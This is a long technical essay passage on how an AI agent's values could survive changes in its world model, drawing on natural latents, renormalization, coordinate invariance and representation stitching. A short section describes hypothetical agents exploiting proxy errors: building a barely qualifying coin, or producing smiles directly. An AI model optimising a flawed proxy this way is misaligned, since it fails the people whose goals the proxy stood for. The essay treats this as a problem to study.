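Arbital had no candidate for a general rule of utility rebinding. This is a partial candidate because it covers only concepts that leave at least two separate traces. The agent would still need similar evidence for the bonds between atoms.

Shared observations also handle the symmetry that made de Blanc's method fail. In the two-room world, the sensor gives the same reading in both rooms, so no reading determines which room the agent is in. The theorem then gives no map, which is better than giving a map that depends on a random starting point.

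An agent that uses φ also needs to know how often φ will be wrong. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies a function that is right with high probability. It does when the latent is discrete. The derivation here is not Wentworth and Lorell's, but it relies on a standard inequality from information theory.

Fix a value of M, and let p be the probability of the likeliest value of R. The best guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the entropy of R is always at least 2(1 − p) bits:

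- If p is at least ½, the entropy is no less than that of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The graph of that entropy lies on or above the straight line from 1 bit at p = ½ to 0 bits at p = 1, which is 2(1 − p).
- If p is below ½, the entropy is at least −log₂ p, which is greater than 2(1 − p).

Averaging over the values of M gives

P(misreading) ≤ h/2, where h = H(R | M) in bits.

An error of 0.12 bits therefore means a misreading rate of at most 6%, and 0.058 bits means at most 2.9%. Direct calculation gives a rate of about 1.3% for Carol's coin. The bound can't be improved in general, because if the new latents determine R in 88% of cases and leave it a fair coin toss in the other 12%, h is 0.12 and the best guess is wrong exactly 6% of the time.

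### When the agent seeks out the errors

These rates are averages over the situations the agent expected before it started to act on the translated values. Suppose Carol wants a coin that gives a majority of heads in 1,000 flips, and an agent makes it for her. Weighting a coin costs more the further its bias is from ½. The agent reads the result from the bias and counts any bias above ½ as a success, so it makes the cheapest coin that qualifies, with a bias of 0.501. That coin fails almost half the time. The 1.3% error rate was for a coin chosen at random, but the agent has chosen one of the few coins for which the reading is unreliable.

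An agent that kept the full probabilities P(R | M), instead of a best guess, would notice this particular problem. But it learned those probabilities under ordinary conditions, which its own actions may change. For example, smiles are usually good evidence of happiness, but they would be weaker evidence if the agent acted to produce smiles directly.

The average bound tolerates only limited optimisation. If the agent's actions make no situation more than k times as likely as before, misreadings become at most k times as common. With a starting bound of 6%, the new bound exceeds 100% once k reaches 17, so it guarantees nothing. A capable agent could make a one-in-a-million situation almost certain. The AI that shows people pictures in *The Pointers Problem* has the same fault. A safe translation would need a bound that holds in every situation the agent can bring about, or a limit on how far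 the agent may depart from ordinary situations.

### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that always holds. This is very restrictive, because if every combination of X₁ and X₂ has nonzero probability, f₁ and f₂ must equal the same constant. Useful natural latents are therefore nearly always approximate.

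Sometimes even the best approximation is poor. With two doctors, a constant latent leaves 0.32 bits of shared information unexplained. Using the first doctor's verdict as the latent explains everything the verdicts share, but the second verdict leaves 0.68 bits of that latent undetermined. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen searched numerically through pairs of yes-or-no variables with even odds. The best deterministic latent they found was always either a constant or a copy of one of the variables.

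A looser definition of a natural latent covers more cases. Suppose the temperature affects both whether your bathroom mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, neither observation helps you predict the other. Once you've seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, and vice versa. But you can't work out the exact temperature from either one. The temperature is therefore a *stochastic* natural latent, whereas a *deterministic* one can be read from each observation. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with errors at most a constant times larger. If true, this would be useful because the stochastic kind is easier to find in data.

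*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof in August 2025, but Harwood and Gillen spent about twenty hours working through it and found a fatal flaw in one step. A year later Lorell, working with AI models, produced a new, computer-checked proof, in which the error allowed is 1,771 times the total stochastic error. Other contributors then brought this factor below 7 and showed that it must be greater than 2. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.01 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows 17.7 bits of error, which is too much for the result to be useful. A factor of 7 allows 0.07 bits, and so a misreading rate of at most 3.5% if the new model's latents mediate exactly.

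The deterministic latent may be much coarser than the stochastic one. In the bathroom example, it is roughly whether the temperature is above or below the point where the mirror fogs, and even this requires goose pimples to start at about the same temperature. The concept an agent can safely translate may therefore group 19 and 21 degrees together, even if the agent prefers 21.

### Agreeing on predictions and on parts

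The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the two agents make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) identifies this as a weakness. For example, suppose two discs each hold a million random bits. Alice is sure they are unrelated, while Bob thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that one is a copy of the other. Alice can use a constant as her latent, with no error. Bob's latent is "the shared contents, if the discs are copies", which he can work out from either disc to within about 0.011 bits.

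Under Bob's probabilities, his latent contains about 1,000 bits that Alice's lacks. If their predictions were identical, it would have to be almost a function of hers. A guess that the discs aren't copies would still be right 999 times in 1,000, so how much the difference matters depends on how much Bob cares about the one time they are.

One way to avoid the problem is to use a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs. This version requires the agents to have seen the same data, and doesn't compare their probabilities.

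Better physics changes some predictions by definition. The theorem can still apply despite some of these changes, because the two models need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. The atomic model and the nuclear model disagree about radioactivity but largely agree about chemistry, so the agent can use chemical evidence to carry the concept "carbon" from one model to the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could make their concepts last by choosing ones that are natural over parts of the world their theory already predicts well.

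The guarantee holds only where the old model's predictions are accurate. Inside a star, the atomic model is wrong, so the theorem does not determine which atoms are bonded. It also does not determine which kind of mass a Newtonian agent should value, because rest mass and relativistic mass differ measurably only at speeds where the Newtonian predictions fail.

The agents must also divide the world in the same way. A reader of an earlier post with the same short title, *Natural Latents*, objected that you can't tell from any single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom in the same state could be part of a cat or an elephant. Larger parts do carry this information, as does DNA, so "dog" may be natural over one division and not over another. Larger parts also give tighter bounds, because the error in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem grows with the number of parts. They therefore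 advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. But this helps only if both agents choose suitable parts, and the theorem doesn't specify which parts to use.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation replaces the single latent with a family of latents, each of which contributes to its own subset of the observations. For example, suppose 36 points on a plane form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups of two. Each cluster's centre affects only the points in that cluster, each group's centre affects the points in both of its clusters, and a shape common to all the clusters affects every point. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's.

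In general, the theory guarantees only that a latent in one model is a function of the matching latent in the other *together with* all the latents that contribute to more of the observations. For example, translating the concept "collie" might also require "dog" and "animal". This need not be a problem for a utility function that can take all three as inputs. But the theory still starts from shared observations. *Condensation and relevance* notes that both approaches assume the agents already agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

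Condensation also has trouble with structure at intermediate scales. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives the example of a tree in a picture. To treat a branch as a separate latent, one should be able to work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch, but a large branch makes up much of that shape. In a random walk, two reasonable models may divide the path at different points, so that each latent in one corresponds to a few latents in the other. The post illustrates its strongest condition with sums of rolls of biased dice and asks for less artificial examples.

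### Friendship, honesty and chairs

The standard examples of natural latents are very different from most human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups and coins as examples, and very rarely discussing anything like friendship, loyalty or goodness.

Readers of the post doubted that some important concepts are natural. One proposed honesty as a test case. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but people don't usually call it dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard ants as partners in communication. A superintelligent system might see humans the same way, and its concept of honesty would not apply to how it treats them. Another reader suspected that chairs have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. A model might not need the category if sitting is irrelevant to its purpose.

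A system that predicts both what people sit on and what they call a chair needs something to explain why the two go together, so it should end up with a latent variable close to the human concept. The same approach is less reassuring for honesty, because it would recover what people call honest, and people don't object to deceptions they never discover.

Some things that people value leave no second record. Wentworth and Lorell point out that when a system retains no information about its past except a conserved quantity, that quantity is the natural latent between its earlier and later states. If a diamond burns in a sealed vessel of oxygen and the vessel then cools, the number of carbon atoms is the same before and after, so it is redundant across the two times. The final state doesn't show whether the carbon began as diamond or soot, because the carbon dioxide is the same in either case.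 An agent that cares whether the diamond ever existed therefore has no guarantee that a model built to explain these two states will contain that fact. The same problem arises for someone who cares about a stranger's pain, if the stranger suffered alone and told nobody.

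## What renormalization offers and where the analogy stops

An engineer can design a safe bridge without using quantum mechanics, as Lauren Greenspan notes in *renormalization roadmap*. Physicists explain why with renormalization, which means repeatedly coarse-graining a physical model and tracking how its parameters change with scale. Some parameters become negligible at larger scales, while others still matter at any scale. If everything an agent valued depended only on the parameters that still matter, discoveries about the fine structure of matter would give it no reason to change its judgements.

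### Removing every second spin

The Ising chain is a simple model of a magnet as a long row of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), in which neighbours tend to point the same way. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K · Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁), where the coupling K is larger in a colder magnet.

To see the chain from further away, we can remove every second spin. Take three neighbours, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up the contributions from the two possible values of s₂:

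e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)),

where cosh x is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. The result is 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between the outer spins would make agreement e^(2K′) times as likely as disagreement. The two descriptions match if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, so

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

The remaining spins form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. Nothing in this calculation is approximate, and we can repeat it:

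| Times repeated | Original distance between neighbours | Coupling | Neighbours agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 51% |

A weak magnetic field h, which favours spins that point up, grows instead, because each step multiplies it by 1 + tanh 2K. Starting from K = 1, a field of 0.01 grows to 0.020, 0.037, 0.059 and 0.072, then settles at 0.074 because there is almost no coupling left. From a distance, the chain looks just like one with no coupling and a field of 0.074.

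### Fixed points, relevance and universality

A fixed point is a model that coarse-graining leaves unchanged. Without a field, the Ising chain has two. When the coupling K is zero, the spins are independent, and when K is infinite, they are all aligned. Each round of coarse-graining moves any coupling in between closer to zero.

Physicists call a small departure from a fixed point *relevant* if it grows with each step, *irrelevant* if it shrinks and *marginal* if it stays the same size. The same coupling can be irrelevant at one fixed point and relevant at another. Near K = 0, each step changes K to about K², so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and the coupling is irrelevant. Near infinite K, we can measure the departure by e^(−2K), which roughly doubles at each step, so the coupling is relevant.

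*Universality* means that models with different microscopic details flow to the same fixed point and share the same large-scale behaviour. Random walks are a simple example. Suppose one particle moves one place at each step, while another stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two places. Both are equally likely to go left or right when they move. Their chances of being at the starting point are 0 and 0.75 after one step, but 0.0796 and 0.0799 after a hundred. By then, these chances depend almost entirely on the average and spread of a single step, which are the same for both particles.

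In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues quantified this loss of detail using Fisher information, which measures how much the probabilities of observations change when a parameter changes slightly. They studied a random walk with seven parameters, one for each distance a particle could move in a step. After one step, all seven were equally easy to measure. After many steps, most combinations of them had almost no effect on where the particles were.

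They also studied a two-dimensional Ising model with 13 parameters at its critical temperature, where fluctuations occur at every scale. As they observed fewer spins, only two combinations of parameters, corresponding to the temperature and the magnetic field, kept most of their importance. The same model describes density fluctuations in a fluid near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, although a fluid has no spins.

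### The analogy for values

Let M be a world model, T one step of coarse-graining and V the agent's value mapping. The analogy requires the agent's judgements to depend only on what is left after n steps:

V(M) = v(TⁿM),

where v is a rule for judging coarse models. If a discovery replaces M with a more detailed model M\* and both lead to the same coarse model, the agent's judgements stay exactly the same.

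In practice the two coarse models will differ slightly. Suppose the new detail has size δ and each step multiplies it by λ. Suppose also that no action's expected utility changes by more than L times whatever is left of the detail. After n steps, each expected utility is wrong by at most

L · λⁿ · δ.

The best action stays best if it leads the next best by at least twice the error bound. With L = 100, λ = ½, n = 10 and δ = 1, the error is at most 0.1, so a lead of 0.2 is enough. If the detail is relevant, with λ = 2 and the other values unchanged, the bound is 102,400, which is too large to show that the best action stays the same.

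So the new detail must be irrelevant in the renormalization sense, and there must be enough steps between the scale of the discovery and the scale of what the agent values. An agent that cares where the random walkers are after a hundred steps meets these conditions, but one that cares how many of them moved on the first step does not.

The factor L must also be finite, which rules out some apparently harmless details. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour. For example, suppose a ball rolls to the lowest point of a landscape with height −x² + ux⁴. It stops about 7 units from the centre if u is 0.01 and about 71 units away if u is 0.0001. An agent that dropped u because it was small would wrongly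 predict that the ball never stops.

An irrelevant change also differs from a change of description, which *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) calls redundant. An irrelevant change makes a real difference that fades at larger scales, whereas a redundant one makes no difference to the theory at any scale. Adding isotopes to an atomic model is a real change, even if it has no effect on a bridge.

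### Relevance as information

To use renormalization on an unfamiliar system, one must first find the variables worth keeping. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, summarize a small region by the variables that share the most information with its distant surroundings. They leave a gap between the region and those surroundings so that purely local patterns don't affect the choice. Natural latents are similar in that they also capture information shared by separate parts of the world.

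Suppose a region contains three spins. Two of them always agree but have no connection to anything else. The third agrees with a distant spin 79% of the time. If the summary can hold only one bit, recording the matching pair describes two of the three spins but gives no information about the surroundings. Recording the third spin instead gives 0.26 bits of information about the surroundings.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a neural network to find such summaries. For blocks of four spins in a two-dimensional Ising model, it learned to use their average direction, as physicists had long done by hand. In another test they added tightly linked pairs of spins as noise, and the network left them out of its summaries despite their regular pattern. Repeating the procedure located the critical temperature to within 1%. It also gave 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with an exact value of 1, for the critical exponent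 that describes how quickly the range of correlations grows near that temperature.

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, proved that for a broad class of physical systems this informational kind of relevance matches the physicists' kind. They looked for the summary H of a region's state R that minimises

I(R; H) − β · I(H; E),

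where E is the state of the distant surroundings, I is shared information and β sets how much storage each bit about the surroundings is worth. Below a threshold value of β, the best summary stores nothing. Just above it, the summary depends only on the most relevant quantity in the physicists' sense. In the Ising chain with K = 1, their formula gives a threshold of about 8.8 if four links separate the region from its surroundings, and 78 if eight do.

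These results give the analogy a precise method, but the method depends on the choice of E. Gordon and colleagues write that relevant features are "only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand". Physicists choose the distant surroundings as E because they want to predict large-scale behaviour. An agent could use its own utility as E, and the summary would then keep whatever affects utility. But the agent would already need utilities for the fine states, as it does with bisimulation.

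### Renormalization of neural networks

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to neural networks, mostly to explain how networks learn or to make them easier to interpret. The first difficulty is that a network has no obvious equivalent of distance. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) say that the field lacks a precise notion of "scale" in data or models. For networks close to a mathematically simple limit, they order patterns in the data by strength, remove the weakest and rescale the rest. This lets them classify changes to the network as relevant or irrelevant, and they find a form of universality when the training set is large.

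Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, constructed a distance between neurons instead. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Their network had 500 hidden neurons and learned to add numbers modulo 97. They calculated how strongly each pair of neurons interacts, arranged the neurons in a line with strongly interacting ones close together, and merged neighbours in pairs. They predicted five critical exponents from the change in the average interactions, and the predictions agreed with direct measurements to within 1–10%.

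The agreement is impressive, but it provides little support for the analogy with values. The nearest pairs of neurons interacted only about twice as strongly as the most distant ones, so interaction strength depends only weakly on "distance". Chen and colleagues also tracked just two quantities, and both grew in magnitude under coarse-graining (one step multiplied them by about 1.57 and −1.62), so their calculation contains no irrelevant detail that fades away.

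Relevance can also depend on the data. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, studied attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. They trained small networks on artificial sequences of 16 symbols. In one set, the correlation between symbols was multiplied by 0.86 for each position separating them, leaving 47% after five positions. In the other, the factor was 0.44, leaving less than 2%. Attention greatly improved predictions for the first set but made no difference to the final error for the second. An agent that discarded a detail as irrelevant in one environment might need it in another.

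*Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) measures whether networks with different internal settings come to represent the same thing. Its score is 1 if a chosen feature of the learned representation contains no detectable information about those settings, and 0 if it contains as much as the network's raw activity. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96 during training, but the researchers had to specify in advance which hidden quantity the representation should capture. The score also rose to about 0.85 when they scrambled the training targets, so much of the increase did not depend on learning the task.

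For AI safety, Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that changes to supposedly irrelevant parts of a network can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than a known amount. A stable value mapping needs a very similar guarantee. But their paper is a research agenda that leaves both the toy model and the practical tool for future work. *renormalization roadmap* adds that it is unclear whether abstract notions such as "deception" emerge naturally in a network's own concepts.

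### More than one way to coarse-grain

The Ising chain also shows how much depends on the choice of variables. Instead of each spin's direction, we can record whether each pair of neighbours agrees. Together with the direction of the first spin, these records contain the same information as the full list of spins. With K = 1 and no field, each pair agrees with probability 88%, independently of the others. If we repeatedly remove every second record, the rest still show agreement 88% of the time, so the coupling stays the same. It fades if we repeatedly remove every second spin instead.

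An agent that values agreement between neighbours would prefer the second scheme, but the physics of the chain doesn't require it. Physicists often narrow the choice by requiring interactions to stay local, so that each part affects mainly the parts near it. Both schemes keep the chain's interactions local. In two dimensions, as Greenspan and colleagues note, simply removing spins does not, because the exact result contains couplings between distant spins. Dropping these couplings makes the model local again, but it no longer preserves the original predictions exactly.

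Coarse-graining also goes in the opposite direction from discovery, because it removes detail. If K is 1 and the two outer spins both point up, the removed spin between them also pointed up with probability 98%. If the outer spins differ, it was equally likely to point either way. The coarse chain doesn't record which way the removed spin pointed. An agent that moves from a coarse model to a fine one can coarse-grain the new model and check whether it recovers the old one. But this check doesn't assign values to the distinctions that coarse-graining removes, and preserving their average utility doesn't determine their individual values either.

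### Does thermodynamics depend on the observer?

Defenders of the analogy can point to thermodynamics. Statistical mechanics explains its laws by averaging over molecules, and people often treat this as the standard example of one theory reducing to another. If those averages existed in nature independently of how we describe it, an agent could safely define its values in terms of them.

Critics reply that even this reduction involves choices. Entropy is k ln W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic states that fit the large-scale description. Positions and velocities are continuous, so making W finite requires dividing the possibilities into cells, whose size is arbitrary. The laws of motion also work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so explaining why entropy rises towards the future requires a further assumption, usually that the universe began in a state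 of very low entropy.

The choice of cell size doesn't affect the change in entropy. If a gas expands to twice its volume at the same temperature, each molecule has twice as many cells available, so the entropy rises by k ln 2 per molecule for any cell size. Greenspan and colleagues defend such choices more generally, arguing that in physics many different notions of scale lead to the same large-scale theory.

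The choice of large-scale variables is harder to dismiss. Suppose a wall divides a box, with carbon dioxide made with carbon-12 on the left and an equal amount made with carbon-13 on the right. Someone removes the wall and the gases mix. A chemist who does not distinguish isotopes sees no change and calculates no increase in entropy. One who distinguishes them calculates an increase of k ln 2 per molecule. The second chemist could also have used the mixing to do work, up to about 1.7 kilojoules per mole at room temperature, with membranes that each let only one isotope through.

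A defender can reply that neither chemist's entropy is a matter of taste, because physics determines how much work someone can extract once we specify what they can measure and control. This seems right, but it makes the correct coarse description depend on the agent's abilities, which new physics often extends. Machta and colleagues similarly found that the ranking of parameters disappears if experiments can measure them one at a time.

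David Nolland's *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* offers a more cautious version of the defence. He proposes that we primarily believe in whatever stays the same across all models that fit the evidence, and be ready to revise this when we can measure more finely. In one of his examples, a number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. If we choose the starting number at random and record only which half of the interval the number is in at each step, the results have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin.

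An agent that cares only about the recorded results can ignore whether a doubling rule or pure chance produced them, but an agent that cares whether the future is already settled can't. Nolland's proposal is about what we should believe exists, and showing that an agent should value only those things would take a separate argument.

### Small differences that matter

A detail that seems negligible in a physical description can still determine whether someone lives. Ethanol is the alcohol in wine, but a small glass of methanol can blind or kill. Both are clear liquids, and their molecules differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. At room temperature, a litre of ethanol weighs about 789 grams and a litre of methanol about 792, so a model that describes drinks by volume, density and temperature barely distinguishes them.

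A physicist could reply that the difference was never irrelevant in the technical sense, because the body turns it into a large-scale effect. That reply works if the model includes the drinker, but it doesn't help an agent that has already discarded the difference based on a model of liquids. Such an agent would have to know which systems amplify small differences before it could decide what to ignore. Under Nolland's doubling rule, two starting numbers that differ by one part in a billion can lead to completely different results after only about thirty steps.

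Other details never gain influence at larger scales, but someone may still care about them. The matching spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel added as noise had no effect on their surroundings, so discarding them was correct. But the same rule would discard the pain of a stranger who suffered alone and told nobody. Physical relevance measures influence at a distance, so an agent needs some further reason to treat things without that influence as worthless.

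### Concepts that averaging does not produce

Renormalization also assumes that the old concepts reappear when we average over the new model. Pressure does, because it is the combined effect of many molecules hitting a wall. But averaging does not recover caloric, the fluid that many eighteenth-century chemists believed heat to be. They thought it could flow from one body to another but could not be created or destroyed. Averaging over molecules gives energy and temperature but no such fluid, since friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. An agent that valued warehouses full of caloric would have preferences about where to put the existing supply, but none about making more, because its old physics ruled that out.

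The step between two closely related theories may not be smooth. Sunlight reflected inside a coffee cup forms a bright curve on the surface of the coffee. In the ray theory of light, the brightness along an ideal version of this curve is infinite. In the wave theory, it is finite but increases without limit as the wavelength shrinks towards zero. An agent that valued peak brightness would give up anything else it valued for one such curve under the ray theory, but under the wave theory it would have to weigh the curve's brightness against what it would have to give up.

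## The same model in different coordinates

Because re-embedding a model changes only its variables, it should be the easiest change for an agent's values to survive. If h is the invertible map that turns an old description z into a new one, the new utility function U′ must satisfy

U′(h(z)) = U(z) for every z.

This determines U′ completely, as the pullback of U along the inverse map h⁻¹, and leaves no new distinctions to value.

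An agent can still violate the requirement if its rules use distances or volumes, because these may depend on how the world is described rather than on the world itself.

### Side effects and uniform priors

Suppose a construction robot can finish its job in two ways. One leaves a new cube of rubble with 0.9-metre edges on clear ground. The other enlarges an existing cube's edges from 1 metre to 1.5 metres. The robot's model could record each cube's edge length, z, or its volume, z³.

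| Variable in the model | New cube | Enlarged cube | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (metres) | 0 to 0.9, a change of 0.9 | 1 to 1.5, a change of 0.5 | enlarged cube |
| Volume (cubic metres) | 0 to 0.729, a change of 0.729 | 1 to 3.375, a change of 2.375 | new cube |

One way to discourage side effects is to penalize the agent in proportion to how far it moves the world from its starting state. With this penalty, the robot enlarges the old cube if its model stores edge lengths and makes a new one if its model stores volumes, even though both models describe the same rubble.

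The robot can avoid the reversal by converting the distance as well, so that d′(w₁, w₂) = d(h⁻¹(w₁), h⁻¹(w₂)). But then the original distance is part of the robot's values, and someone has to decide whether edges or volumes matter. The robot could instead compare the probabilities it predicts with and without its action, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which stays the same under any invertible change of variables. But this is a crude measure of harm, because if the robot is certain of both outcomes, moving a pebble and demolishing a house both give an infinite divergence.

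Uniform priors, the continuous version of counting every state equally, have the same problem. Suppose the agent knows only that a cube's edge is between 0 and 2 metres, and it can pay 3 for a one-cubic-metre crate. Fitting the cube into the crate is worth 10. If every edge length is equally likely, the cube fits with probability ½ and buying the crate has an expected value of 2. If every volume from 0 to 8 cubic metres is equally likely, the probability is ⅛ and the expected value is −1.75.

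A prior that is uniform over edge lengths has a density of 1/(6w^⅔) over volumes w, which again gives a probability of ½. Converting the density correctly keeps the agent consistent, but the agent still has to choose which variable to start with. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior based on Fisher information that gives the same probabilities in any coordinates, though this prior depends on what the agent plans to measure.

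### Why learned models have no fixed coordinates

A neural network computes its output through intermediate lists of numbers, called hidden states. The training loss depends only on the output. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that multiplying a hidden state by any invertible matrix M leaves the network's function unchanged if the inverse of M is built into the later layers.

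Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, and the network outputs a + b. Another network could store 10b instead of b and multiply it by 0.1 in the next layer, which gives the same output. In the first network, raising a by 3 changes the hidden state more than raising b by 1 does. In the second network it changes the hidden state less, because raising b by 1 raises the stored number by 10.

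To convert anything from one network to the other, we also need to know what kind of object it is. A *probe* is a list of weights for computing a score from the hidden state. A *steering direction* is a displacement we add to the hidden state to change the network's behaviour. In the example, the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), while the displacement (1, 1) becomes (1, 10). The probe gives this displacement a score of 2 in both networks.

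A utility function that is a weighted sum of hidden numbers is a probe. Suppose it weights a and b equally. If someone mistakenly converts it as a displacement, its weights in the second network are 1 and 10. An outcome with a = 3 and b = 0 still scores 3, but one with a = 0 and b = 1 scores 100 instead of 1. In general, displacements convert by M and probes by the inverse transpose of M. The two rules agree if M is a rotation, so it matters which transformations can relate two trained networks.

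### What training determines

Statisticians call a model identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two versions that make the same predictions differ only by a transformation in that class. Sometimes the class is very large. For example, you can rotate two independent quantities with identical bell curves by any angle to get another such pair, so you can't tell from any amount of data which pair was the original. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent sources also generally can't be recovered after an unknown nonlinear mixing without further assumptions.

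Language models are more constrained. *All or None* (2024) recounts earlier proofs that if two next-word predictors give the same probabilities, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. The proofs require both representations to have the same number of dimensions and the data to be diverse enough to use every dimension. *All or None* relaxes both conditions by using a looser form of equivalence. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to internal layers, whose representations are nearly identifiable up to a rigid transformation if the rest of the network doesn't stretch or compress small distances too much. Murphy and Brostow note that some methods that train a network on matching pairs of views determine its representation up to a rotation.

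| Remaining freedom | What stays fixed | What is undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Order and units of the variables | Which variables there are | Their names and relative sizes |
| Rotation, reflection or shift | Distances and angles | Which directions count as separate variables |
| Any invertible linear map | Straight lines, and which scores are weighted sums | Distances and angles |
| Any invertible map | Which states are distinct | Whether utility is a weighted sum, and everything else above |

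A penalty based on straight-line distance is safe only in the second row. Even there, the theorems, like those on natural latents, compare only models that make the same predictions.

### Features one way, rewards the other

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré work out how rewards convert when the map between two ontologies is linear. For a course of events ξ, the vector λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present. The value a person assigns to ξ is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by the reward R for that feature.

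In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Four equations determine four rewards: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

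Suppose a second model replaces rule-breaking and moral lessons with their sum and their difference. To keep every rating the same, it must assign −1.5 to the sum and −0.5 to the difference. The first story has a sum of 2 and a difference of 0, so it still gets −3.

The general rule takes one line. If a linear ontology translation Ψ turns the new feature strengths λ̂ into the old ones, then

⟨λ, R⟩ = ⟨Ψλ̂, R⟩ = ⟨λ̂, ΨᵀR⟩,

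where ⟨ , ⟩ is the weighted sum and Ψᵀ is the transpose of Ψ. The map carries features from the new model to the old one, and its transpose carries rewards from the old model to the new one. This is the rule for probes.

People rate what they believe happened, which may not be what did happen. Lang and Forré's *belief model* therefore includes the features, their true strengths, the strengths a person would infer from each observation, and the set of rewards considered possible. A morphism between two belief models is a linear map on rewards that preserves the true values and the person's ratings. Their theorem states that if Ψ correctly translates the true and the believed strengths, its transpose is a morphism. The theorem also requires the translated rewards to be in the second model's set of possible rewards, a condition missing from the printed statement. A morphism exists exactly when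 the second model can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the first allows.

Their example of a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid shows why that condition matters. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one, so the evaluator's ratings can't rule out a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. If the model allows only rewards that treat mirror images alike, the ratings determine the reward. The model has the same features with or without this restriction.

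Requiring the map to be linear rules out some changes of coordinates. For example, if Alice values the volume of a block and the new model stores only its edge length, no linear map recovers the volume.

### Joining separately trained networks

*R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) tests how well such maps work in practice on driving programs. It splits each program into an encoder, which turns images into a hidden state, and a controller, which turns the hidden state into actions. It then describes each image by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor images, measured by the cosine of the angle between their hidden states. This cosine doesn't change if the whole space rotates or grows, but it does change under a general linear map. Controllers trained on these *relative representations* can work with encoders from other programs.

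A later method by the same group, which Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) present in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, needs no special training. It uses matching pairs of images to estimate an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. To get the pairs, they recolour images or replay the same actions in two versions of the game. They then join encoders and controllers from separately trained programs in a car-racing game with green, red or blue grass:

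| Method | Average scores, standard task | Average scores, slow task |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | −4 to 175 | 83 to 148 |
| Relative representations | 776 to 810 | 268 to 564 |
| Affine map | 786 to 859 | 746 to 824 |

The slow-task scores vary a lot between training runs, but the affine map clearly helps. It was much less successful in a spacecraft-landing game, where joined programs did far worse than programs trained as a whole. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that small errors in the map can send the lander off course and make it crash. So a map with a low average error can still be useless for some goals.

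These methods need matching images. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, do without matching examples altogether. A text embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, and different models give lists that aren't directly comparable. Their program, vec2vec, trains on a million passages from one model and a million different passages from another. It learns translations that meet four conditions:

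- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from the target model's own vectors.
- Encoding a vector and decoding it into its own space should recover it.
- Translating there and back should also recover it.
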